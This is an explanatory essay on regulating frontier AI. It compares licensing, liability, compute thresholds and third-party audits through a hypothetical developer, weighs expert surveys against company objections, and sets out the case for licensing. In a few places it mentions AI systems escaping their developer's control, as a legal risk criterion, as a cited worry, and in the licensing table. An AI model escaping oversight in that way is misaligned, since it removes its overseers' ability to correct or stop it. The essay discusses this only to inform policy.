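# How independent experts disagree about AI regulation, and what that says about companies' objections

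## Four ways to regulate frontier AI, and why independent opinion matters

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, bills and voluntary schemes for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators write these rules with very large accidents and attacks in mind. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

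Much of the debate over how to regulate frontier AI concerns licensing, liability, compute thresholds and mandatory third-party audits. Independent experts, meaning researchers and scholars with no job, equity or contract at an AI company, disagree about all four, even where they agree that the risks are grave. Frontier developers, who have money at stake, also object to particular rules. Outsiders can use the disagreement among independent experts to judge the companies' objections.

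### One model release under four rules

Suppose a company called Tarn starts training a model in January, finishes in June and releases it in September. The following March, a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital group's computers. Operations stop for a week, and several patients suffer serious harm.

A licensing law would affect Tarn earliest. Under licensing, a company needs a public authority's permission before it may train or release a model, so Tarn would apply the previous autumn if the law covers training, or over the summer if it covers only release. It would submit test results and security plans, then wait while officials checked them against a standard and decided whether to grant permission, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. The state would also need a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging a model before it reaches the market, which take months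 if not years to set up, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

A duty to register differs from a licence, though it can look like one on paper. From January 2027, the Illinois act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that the statement holds identifying information and points of contact. Tarn would have to file a form and pay the fee, but it would not have to persuade an official that the model is safe enough.

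Under a liability rule, Tarn doesn't have to file anything or get permission in September. The rule comes into play in March, when the injured patients sue. If the standard is negligence, Tarn pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The patients would have to show, for example, that a careful developer would have tested the model for hacking ability and that Tarn didn't. If the standard is strict liability, Tarn pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The dispute in court is then about causation, meaning whether the gang would have managed the break-in without the model.

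The prospect of paying can change what Tarn does long before March. If a safeguard costs $3 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, it reduces the expected loss by $10 million. A company that expects to bear the whole loss will therefore buy it. Under negligence, the company will buy it if it thinks a court would find it careless to omit the safeguard. In both cases, Tarn has less reason to buy the safeguard if it could never pay $1 billion, or if it doubts that victims could trace the harm to its model.

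A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic a chip performs), above which legal duties apply. Tarn can estimate its total before training begins. If it runs 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the Illinois act's threshold of 10²⁶. The act also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it afterwards. Some proposals instead use a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do and is usually paired with the safeguards the model would then need. Tarn could forecast in January whether its model would reach a capability threshold, but it could not measure this until there was a model to test.

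A third-party audit is an assessment of a model or developer by a body that is neither the developer nor its agent. In Illinois, the audit happens every year, regardless of when Tarn releases a model. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and Tarn may not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor reports whether Tarn has substantially complied with the act, which includes following the safety framework Tarn wrote and published. A bad report does not stop a release, but it goes to the state in redacted form, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one.

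### Before harm, after harm, and who is covered

Licences and audits bind Tarn whether or not anyone ever gets hurt, while liability applies only after an injury. The difference matters mostly because it determines what regulators and courts have to know, and when. A licensing authority must judge in August whether the model is dangerous, and it may hold back a harmless model or pass a harmful one. A court sitting after the hospital attack doesn't have to forecast anything, because the injury has already happened. But it still has to establish what the model contributed, and it can offer the patients only money.

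An audit requires less foresight than a licence if, as in Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer kept its commitments without judging whether those commitments were good enough. Incident reporting, which often accompanies these instruments, happens after an incident but is meant to prevent another. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

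A compute threshold belongs on neither side of this division. It decides which companies and models a rule covers, but requires nothing of Tarn by itself. A licence, a liability rule or an audit decides what a covered company must do or pay, and a threshold can be combined with any of them. The Illinois act joins a compute threshold and a revenue test to a yearly audit and a filing duty. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, combines the same 10²⁶ threshold (or a compute cost above $100 million) with a liability shield. It would free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol, followed it, and issued a transparency report. A merely careless developer could meet these conditions and owe the victims nothing. The hospital attack is too small to count,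 because the bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

A company that says it opposes a bill hasn't made clear which parts it objects to. It may accept the audit but dislike where the threshold is set, or the reverse. A design objection is an objection to how a rule is built, rather than to having a rule at all, and most disputes among independent experts are of this kind.

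### What exists in December 2026

Compute thresholds and an audit mandate are now law in parts of the United States, and no-fault liability is about to take effect in Europe. California, New York and Illinois all use the same compute threshold, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. California has added a voluntary scheme for independent assessors, which takes effect on 1 January according to the Office of Senator McNerney, the legislator behind it. EU authorities began enforcing the AI Act in August. A revised EU directive will also make manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A separate proposal on AI liability was withdrawn. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described renewed calls for one,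 and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over the idea in October.

Licensing has made the least progress. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release and said the programme does not authorise any mandatory licensing, in a clause quoted by Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. China comes closest to licensing, because public generative AI services there that could sway public opinion must complete a filing or registration with the internet regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 completed national filings by the end of 2025. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that regulators may take down services that skip this step. However, the requirement depends on a service's public reach, and there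 is no special tier for frontier models.

### Why would a company that fears AI oppose a rule about it?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for AI safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced systems. Later that month he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet industry often resists when legislators draft rules. Even California's voluntary assessor scheme drew opposition from tech trade associations, though AI safety groups supported it, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The June executive order was reportedly edited to respond to industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Trade associations speak for many kinds of firm, so their opposition is weak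 evidence of what any one frontier developer thinks, but industry resistance is common enough to need explaining.

One explanation is that the warnings are for show, or that they stop at the point where a rule would cost money. Another is that a person can believe both that the danger is grave and that the proposed rule is bad. People outside the companies also hold views of this kind, and Tarn's lobbyists could repeat their arguments almost word for word. The Stanford HAI brief granted that the demand for regulation may reflect legitimate concerns, but argued that licensing could at worst undermine public safety by impeding useful safety research and concentrating the market in a few rich firms. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, prefers mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track" (*Regulating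 the Frontier*, 2026).

This suggests a test, the independent-expert comparison, which judges a company's objection by how many independent experts share it. Suppose Tarn says that a compute threshold will catch the wrong models. If a good share of the researchers who know the subject and gain nothing from the answer agree, then an informed person can reach that objection on its merits, and Tarn may well have done so. If hardly any agree, Tarn's financial interest becomes the more likely explanation. The comparison only changes how likely each explanation is, because a company can adopt a respectable argument for purely commercial reasons, or be alone in an honest belief because it has seen data that nobody else has.

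Whether Tarn believes its own argument matters because legislators in this field often can't check the argument themselves. When they can, a good argument is reason enough to change the bill, whatever Tarn privately thinks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's law relies on frontier developers to design their own risk practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The Stanford brief described the same dependence as "a dangerous dynamic" because the few private actors who know the risks have interests of their own. When Tarn says that a required test cannot be run reliably, a committee with no laboratory is partly taking Tarn's word for it, and that word is better evidence if Tarn believes what it says.

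A company that sincerely objects to where a threshold is set should drop the objection once the threshold moves. If the objection was a pretext, the company is likely to raise another, and the sponsor will have weakened the bill without gaining the company's support. Nix (2026) reported in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that members of Congress were finding little agreement on what action to take, so a sponsor has good reason to want to know which concessions would win support.

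### Sincere, self-interested, correct

Arguments about lobbying tend to conflate three questions about a company's objection, though answering one does not settle the others. The objection is sincere if the people who set the company's position believe the reason they give for it. It is self-interested if the company stands to gain when the objection prevails, and correct if what it says about the rule is true.

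Tarn complains that there are too few competent auditors to carry out a yearly audit. The complaint is self-interested, because Tarn would save money if the audit were dropped. Tarn's executives may still believe it, and they may be right, or they may be wrong, perhaps because people find it easy to believe what suits them. The shortage could be real even if the complaint came from a lobbyist who had never looked into the matter and made it because it polls well with legislators. Calling Tarn self-interested is therefore usually accurate, but it does little to settle whether there are too few auditors.

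A company's interests can also lead it to support a rule. If licences burden small firms more than large ones, as the Stanford brief warned, a large developer that asks for licensing may profit from it. The same three questions therefore apply to Altman's 2023 request to the Senate as to any objection.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of a company's interest comes from its accounts and market position. Whether its objection is correct depends on the argument and on facts about models, courts or auditors. Sincerity is the hardest to observe from outside, because the best evidence (internal memos, what executives say in private) rarely becomes public. The comparison with independent experts is most useful here. It also has some bearing on correctness, since an objection that many informed people share is somewhat more likely to be right. It reveals nothing about self-interest,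 because Tarn saves the same money on a cancelled audit whether or not professors agree with it.

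## What surveys of experts found

Surveys are the closest thing to a count of the informed, independent people who share a company's objection. At least five since 2023 are relevant to frontier AI rules. Experts in these surveys overwhelmingly say companies should have outside audits, although an American panel placed compulsory audits among the least promising options. Experts disagree mildly about compute thresholds. The surveys hardly cover licensing and liability, so there is no such count for two of the four disputes.

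### Near-unanimity about good practice

Agreement looked strongest in spring 2023, before any of the American or European AI laws described above existed. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the labs. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the 51 people who replied gave the statements an average rating of 1.39.

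All but one of the respondents (98 percent) agreed that labs should have third parties audit their models. Testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release and hiring people to attack the model each had the same level of support. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. The most contested statement was that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and 16.2 percent disagreed with it.

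The survey's design made it easy for respondents to agree with the statements. The researchers drew the statements from practices that labs had already adopted or planned, from proposals in the literature and from conversations with experts, so most already had some support before the survey began. Respondents could support all 50 without making any trade-offs. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement. The researchers also chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, a field that probably attracts people who already want precautions.

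The statements also concerned what labs should do, not what the law should require of them. Schuett and colleagues described a path in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators write the standards into law. They meant the survey mainly to help best practices emerge. An expert can believe that every lab should hire auditors and still think a law requiring it is premature or badly drafted. One of the few items that involved the state, a duty to notify a government body before deployment, had one of the five lowest average scores (0.9). That may reveal little about attitudes to government, because notifying other labs scored even lower (0.4). A duty to notify is also a much weaker requirement than a licence.

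A 2024 survey asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would work, rather than what companies should do. The measures ranged from technical methods, such as making a trained model unlearn dangerous knowledge, to registering large training runs in advance. Between 62 and 87 percent of the experts, depending on the kind of harm, called third-party audits before deployment effective.

The researchers told these respondents to assume competent legal enforcement. That assumption is sensible for learning whether a measure could reduce risk in principle, but it also excludes most of what opponents of a mandate worry about. A respondent who thought audits would fail because the agency would be understaffed, or because developers would shop around for lenient auditors, could not say so. The 62 to 87 percent figures are therefore stronger evidence that experts think good audits help than that they would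 back a particular audit bill.

### Milder views on compute, stronger ones on accreditation

Opinion looked less settled in autumn 2024, when the questions became more specific. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had led the 2023 survey and now worked on a larger one about thresholds with Oxford researchers and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part and 116 finished. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the other 111 went to outside researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Among participants who gave their sector, about a quarter worked in academia, another quarter in the public sector, and slightly over a fifth each in private companies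 and civil society.

These experts rated 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2. They disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be based on training compute. Its average rating was 0.28, barely on the side of agreement, and its standard deviation was 0.97.

A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. If the experts had spread themselves evenly over the five possible answers, scored from −2 to 2, the squared distances from the average would be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their mean is 2, so the standard deviation would be the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, it would be 2. The most divisive of the 98 statements had a standard deviation of 0.97, well below both figures.

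A standard deviation of 0.97 is compatible with a good deal of mild disagreement about compute thresholds, though the experts did not split into two strongly opposed groups. For example, 100 experts would produce an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.98, almost exactly the published figures, if 48 somewhat agreed, 24 somewhat disagreed, 20 were neutral, 5 strongly agreed and 3 strongly disagreed. A group of 64 mild supporters and 36 mild opponents would produce nearly the same figures. In both examples, a substantial minority leans against compute thresholds, and few people on either side feel strongly.

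The experts' support for compute thresholds depended heavily on what the thresholds would be used for. They tended to agree that a threshold can identify systems for further scrutiny (an average of 0.68). They agreed much more firmly that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk (1.20). If a model exceeds a threshold, they thought the company should carry out further risk assessments (0.97) and tell an independent public body (0.79). They disagreed with having a single compute threshold (−0.53) but had no clear view on whether there should be at least two (0.24). These two statements also had the survey's highest shares of "I don't know" responses, at 12.4 and 13.7 percent.

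Because the answers vary so much with the wording, a company's objection has to be compared with a survey statement that closely matches it. If Tarn tells a committee that a compute figure cannot by itself show that a model is dangerous, most of the OECD panel would agree. If Tarn opposes using compute even to decide which models deserve a closer look, it holds the less popular view, although some respondents would agree, particularly those in the private sector. If Tarn argues that AI companies alone should set the thresholds, it has almost no support, since that statement got the lowest score of all 98 (−1.43). Reporting only that "experts are divided on compute thresholds" could make any of these positions look respectable.

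The panel's views on auditors also depended on the details. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders scored 1.56, the highest in the survey. Respondents preferred that accredited third parties do the checking (1.28), meaning auditors that an official body has recognised as sufficiently competent and independent. They gave less support to state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). When the statement allowed "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, the average dropped to 0.46 and the standard deviation rose to 0.903, among the five highest.

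Many experts probably want outside auditors only if they are accredited. The statement was awkwardly worded, though. An expert who insists on accreditation ought to disagree with it, but one who reads it quickly may agree because it also mentions accredited auditors. Some of the spread may therefore come from experts interpreting the statement differently. Even so, the drop from 1.28 to 0.46 is large, and it suggests a real dispute over whether to require audits now, with whatever auditors exist, or to build an accreditation system first.

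The survey's statements closest to licensing were about when development or deployment should stop. Respondents agreed (1.27) that a company should pause if its model crosses a red line, meaning a capability that no safeguard could make acceptable. They agreed less (0.83) that it should pause if its model reaches a capability threshold for which it has no adequate safeguards. The average was 0.00 for a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold, defined by the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk. A licensing authority that had to base decisions on such estimates would face the same difficulty. But an expert who wants companies to pause may not want an official to have the power to make them do so.

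The survey also assumed that thresholds of some kind would exist. The researchers did not ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, and they acknowledged that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The number of respondents fell from about 160 on the opening questions to about 114 on auditors. The researchers called their results "suggestive rather than authoritative", which seems right.

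### An American panel doubts mandates, a European one doubts self-regulation

A few months later, experts in the United States were much more pessimistic about compulsory rules. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In January and February 2025, RAND held three rounds with 24 experts in AI technology and policy, who assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might push developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

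Respondents rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising categories. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors as the least promising. Licensing would fit best under restrictions on actors, but that category is broader, so its low rating may partly reflect other kinds of restriction.

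The panel had little enthusiasm for any category, however. It rated most as having "uncertain desirability and feasibility", and its doubts about feasibility had grown by the end of the study. It also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

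Twenty-four people are too few to estimate what share of American experts oppose a mandate, since each counts for more than 4 percent. Even fewer may have finished the study. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the study, gives a figure of 16, which would fit with people dropping out between rounds, though RAND's own summary gives only the figure of 24. The experts also saw one another's answers before giving their final ratings, so those ratings are not separate opinions, and a shift towards pessimism can reflect persuasion, new information or deference. This makes the ratings more useful for judging which arguments survive discussion, but less useful for estimating how many experts hold a view.

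European experts had viewed voluntary measures very differently the year before. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to take part in a two-round study in mid-2024. Twenty-nine took part, and only 12 answered both rounds. In the second round, 80% of participants, or roughly 16 people, disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice.

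This was a Policy Delphi, a variant designed to bring out disagreement rather than reach consensus. The researchers let new people join for the second round and did not show them the full results of the first, so the findings are more like two small polls than the conclusions of one panel that reached agreement through discussion. Fifty-eight percent thought the EU should proactively regulate the computing power, chips and infrastructure behind AI, which was below the researchers' lowest cut-off for consensus. That question was about regulating hardware as such, so an expert could reject the idea and still support a compute threshold.

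The American and European results don't show that Americans trust companies and Europeans don't, because the surveys asked different questions. The European experts said what policy should be, just after Europe had adopted a binding AI law. The United States had no such law, and RAND's panel assessed what could work there as a new administration was taking office. An American expert who thought self-regulation was inadequate might still have rated voluntary standards as the best option available. The difference between what experts want and what they expect also explains much of the puzzle about audits.

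### Why audits do well in one survey and badly in another

Audits rank near the top of the 2023 list and near the bottom of RAND's, but the researchers asked about them in four different ways.

| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Result for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Whether AGI labs should do it | 98 percent agreed |
| The 2024 survey of 27 measures | Whether it would be effective, assuming competent legal enforcement | 62 to 87 percent said yes, depending on the harm |
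| Schuett and colleagues, OECD survey | Who should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 for accredited auditors, 0.46 for "unaccredited or accredited" ones |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Whether a mandate is desirable and feasible in the United States | Among the three least promising of 11 categories |

One person could give all of these answers without changing her mind. A law professor might believe that a competent outside audit would catch dangerous flaws, that few competent auditors exist, and that Congress won't pass a mandate for years. In 2023, she would strongly agree that labs should commission audits. In 2024, told to assume competent enforcement, she would call audits effective. She would tell the OECD that auditors need accreditation. She would tell RAND that a mandate is a poor prospect, because she would now have to consider the shortage of auditors and how unlikely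 Congress is to act soon.

The European study is direct evidence that this happens. Ojanen and colleagues asked the same people about the same statements twice, once for desirability and once for probability. One statement was that strong instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. Eighty-six percent called that desirable and 28 percent called it likely. The same panel would have appeared close to consensus or widely doubtful, depending on which question a researcher asked. This 58-point gap between two questions to one small panel makes the contrast between the 2023 survey and RAND's much less surprising.

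Wording probably explains only part of the difference. RAND's panel was uncertain about the desirability of most categories as well as their feasibility, so some members presumably doubted the merits of mandates. The samples also differed, since the 2023 survey drew on specialists in AGI safety and governance, many of them at the labs, while RAND chose Americans who worked on AI technology or policy. No researcher has put both wordings to the same group of experts, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to wording rather than sampling.

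The distinction affects what a company can fairly conclude from these results. Tarn could accurately cite RAND when it tells a committee that experts rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. But the experts share Tarn's objection only if they meant that audits would not reduce the danger, rather than that Congress would never pass the rule. A rule is politically infeasible partly because companies oppose it, so an expert who expects industry lobbying to defeat an audit mandate will rate it lower. A company that cites this low rating is then using a forecast of its own influence to support its objection. Only experts' doubts about a measure's merit therefore count as agreement with companies.

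Judgements about feasibility also go out of date more quickly than judgements about merit. Less than 18 months after RAND's panel finished, Illinois enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. This does not refute the panel, which was pessimistic about the federal government and whose results led RAND to point to the states. Still, a legislator in December 2026 should give little weight to a general claim from early 2025 that audit mandates are infeasible. Doubts about whether there are enough good auditors deserve more weight, because passing a law does not train auditors.

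### What nobody has asked

No survey isolates independent experts. Among surveys about frontier developers, the one by Schuett and colleagues in 2023 came closest, because it separated lab staff from other respondents. Lab staff were the most supportive, averaging 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, though no single statement showed a significant difference between the groups. These results don't show that AI companies want more oversight than academics do, because the researchers chose lab employees who knew about safety and governance, and what those employees favour may differ from what their companies lobby for.

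The OECD survey separates the private sector from the rest, but that label covers frontier developers, small start-ups and banks alike. A respondent's sector also does not show whether they have a commercial stake. A professor who consults for an AI company counts as an academic in both of Schuett's surveys, which recorded where people worked but not what they owned or who else paid them. The European study comes closest to a panel without company employees, with two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, but it is very small and concerns EU policy.

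Researchers have not made experts choose among the four instruments either. Rating measures one at a time hides the trade-offs that legislators face. An expert who gives high marks to audits, licensing and strict liability may want all three, or may think any one of them is enough and the others are a needless expense. Respondents to the 2024 survey were asked which combination of measures they preferred, but the list consisted mostly of things developers do, such as testing models, filtering their outputs and releasing them in stages. RAND's panel compared kinds of legal measure and identified the most and least promising categories, but its result doesn't show what an expert would give up to get one of them.

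The surveys contain little about liability and licensing. Alongside the expert survey, the OECD ran a public consultation that anyone could join, and 45 people did. When the OECD asked what should happen to systems that exceed a threshold, 13 participants called for accountability and liability requirements, and 5 wanted compulsory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. These answers carry some weight because nobody suggested them to the participants, but the participants were self-selected and did not have to be experts. A call for "liability" could also mean either strict liability or negligence, and liability scholars disagree about which to choose.

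The European study covered both subjects indirectly. Ojanen and colleagues asked whether the EU should concentrate on adapting existing laws to AI instead of passing new ones, such as a directive on AI liability. Sixty-eight percent agreed or were neutral, but some respondents described such a directive as an important addition. In the first round, the researchers had asked about a future in which safety concerns severely restrict the development and release of larger and more capable models. Forty-eight percent thought this desirable, 24 percent undesirable, and the rest were neutral. Licensing is one way to impose such restrictions, and no survey result comes closer to showing how experts divide over it. Only about 21 people answered, so the result would change noticeably if two or three of them changed their minds.

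More recent work has not filled the gap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, had 272 experts rate the severity of AI risks and judge who is responsible for them. A panel of that size could also have been asked whether a developer should need permission before training or only before release, whether it should pay for harm it took reasonable care to prevent, and which of the four instruments a legislature should adopt if it will pass only one. Until a survey asks these questions, the evidence on licensing and liability consists of scholars' published arguments. These show that a position has serious defenders and why they hold it, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

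## The case for licensing frontier models

Supporters of licensing argue that it is too risky to let developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough, because the harm could be permanent, a released model may be impossible to take back, and the developer knows far more about the model than any official does.

### Why the developer should have to prove safety

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms are too severe to leave to liability. A court can order a company to pay for a week of cancelled operations, but it cannot compensate for a pandemic that kills millions, and no company would have enough money to pay the damages.

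American safety law has often followed a disaster. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how a badly prepared antibiotic killed more than 100 people in 1937, and how Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power a year later to review drugs before sale. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants a similar review for AI before a comparable scandal occurs. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a mid-air collision in 1956. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety nonprofits, fear that society might not recover from an AI system that surpasses human intelligence and escapes control.

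A drug company can also recall its pills. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall every copy. But it can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. The recall argument is therefore strongest for published weights. It applies to hosted models mainly if someone steals the weights or if the damage happens before anyone notices.

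An example with invented numbers shows why recall matters. Suppose that releasing Tarn's model now would bring benefits worth $2 billion, with a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. A six-month review would halve the benefits but show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Immediate release has an expected value of 2 − (0.01 × 500), or minus $3 billion. Reviewing it first is worth 0.99 × 1, or about $1 billion. But if Tarn could recall the model after $10 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth 2 − (0.01 × 10), or $1.9 billion, and the review would cost more than it saved.

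The answer also depends on how many dangerous models the review catches. If it caught only half, reviewing before release would be worth (0.995 × 1) − (0.005 × 500), or about minus $1.5 billion. That is better than immediate release but worse than never releasing the model. Supporters of licensing therefore need to show both that the harm would be irreversible and that officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones.

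When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether it can be released. If an official must prove that the model is dangerous, the developer benefits from not looking hard for dangers. If the developer must prove that it is safe, a lack of evidence delays the release, so the developer has a reason to gather evidence. Javorsky's example is thalidomide, a sleeping pill that dozens of countries already allowed when an application reached the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey in 1960. Kelsey could not have shown that it caused birth defects, because the reports from Europe only began in 1961, but she rejected the application because the company had not supplied adequate evidence of safety. Elsewhere, the drug severely harmed at least 10,000 children.

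Kelsey's refusal shows how the burden of proof can protect people from a danger the regulator does not know about. But it is the FDA's most famous success, and one case cannot show how often cautious reviewers delay beneficial products. Javorsky accepts that regulators' risk aversion has made drug development more expensive, as critics of licensing emphasise.

### An early scholarly statement

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) brought many of these ideas together in July 2023, two months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. It identified three problems that set frontier models apart: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, it is hard to reliably prevent misuse of a model already in use, and it is hard to stop its capabilities from spreading.

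They concluded that regulation needs at least three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option they considered for this. Another was to give a supervisory authority enforcement powers, so it could punish breaches without approving each model in advance. They also called industry self-regulation an important first step. The paper is therefore better evidence that its authors wanted binding standards than that they all wanted licences.

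Some of the paper's authors worked at AI companies, so a developer that supports licensing cannot cite it as fully independent support. Academics and research institute staff also signed it, which means critics cannot dismiss its argument as a company position.

The three problems don't all support the same kind of licence. If capabilities can arise unexpectedly, regulators who license a model before training cannot reliably forecast what it will do. That favours reviewing the model again once it exists and monitoring it after release. But the spread of capabilities is a reason to act early, because a thief could copy the weights during training, before any release.

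### From application to withdrawal

No country has a full licensing scheme for frontier models, but supporters have described enough of one to show how it might apply to Tarn. Smith suggests separate licences for the owner of the hardware, the developer that trains the model and the company that deploys it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Tarn rents its chips, so its cloud provider would already hold the hardware licence. Tarn would apply for its training licence in the autumn, before training is due to start in January.

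Tarn would file plans, because there would be no model to test yet. Smith lists controls on who can access the model, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and hardware-based protection for the weights. Tarn would also set out which dangerous capabilities it would test for during training, and how often. Mark and Scher expect developers to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system will be safe enough, before development starts.

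In the summer, Tarn would apply again, this time for a licence to release the model. It would report how well the model could hack computers or help someone make a biological weapon, what hired attackers had got it to do despite its safeguards, and how Tarn had fixed the problems they found. Besides doing the tests, Tarn would have to show that the model behaves safely.

The reviewer could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Smith favored Commerce partly because of duties it had under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Any of these bodies would need its own machine-learning staff, and in 2024 Smith found that most such expertise was in industry and universities. Without such staff, the burden of proof would be a formality,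 because the official could not judge the quality of the evidence Tarn wrote.

If the authority approved the release, it would attach conditions. Tarn might have to monitor what users ask and how the model answers, keep testing it, and report dangers that appear later. These conditions matter because even developers find new capabilities and safety problems after release.

The authority would also need a way to withdraw the licence. Suppose that in November users find a way around the safeguard against biological weapons, and Tarn fails to fix it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules and decisions, normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw a licence. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.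 Once the licence was withdrawn, Tarn would have to cut off its customers, and the authority could order the licensed data centre to stop running the model. If Tarn had published the weights, withdrawal would stop it from distributing them but would not affect existing copies. An authority would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before allowing a company to publish weights, since that permission cannot in practice be undone.

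### Hardware, training, release or company

A legislature could license any one of these stages or a combination of them. It could also license the company, much as banking regulators approve a bank rather than each loan. A company licence would depend on Tarn's management, security and record, and Tarn would keep it from one model to the next.

| What needs a licence | When the authority decides | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
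|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre | Before anyone trains a frontier model there | Training in a place that thieves can easily enter or hack | A dangerous model trained in a secure building |
| The training run | Before training | Careless training and testing, and theft of the unfinished model | Capabilities that nobody predicted |
| The release | After training and testing | Public access to a model that fails its tests | Theft, escape or misuse before release |
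| The company | Before its first frontier model, then at renewal | Development by careless companies | A dangerous model from a company with a good record |

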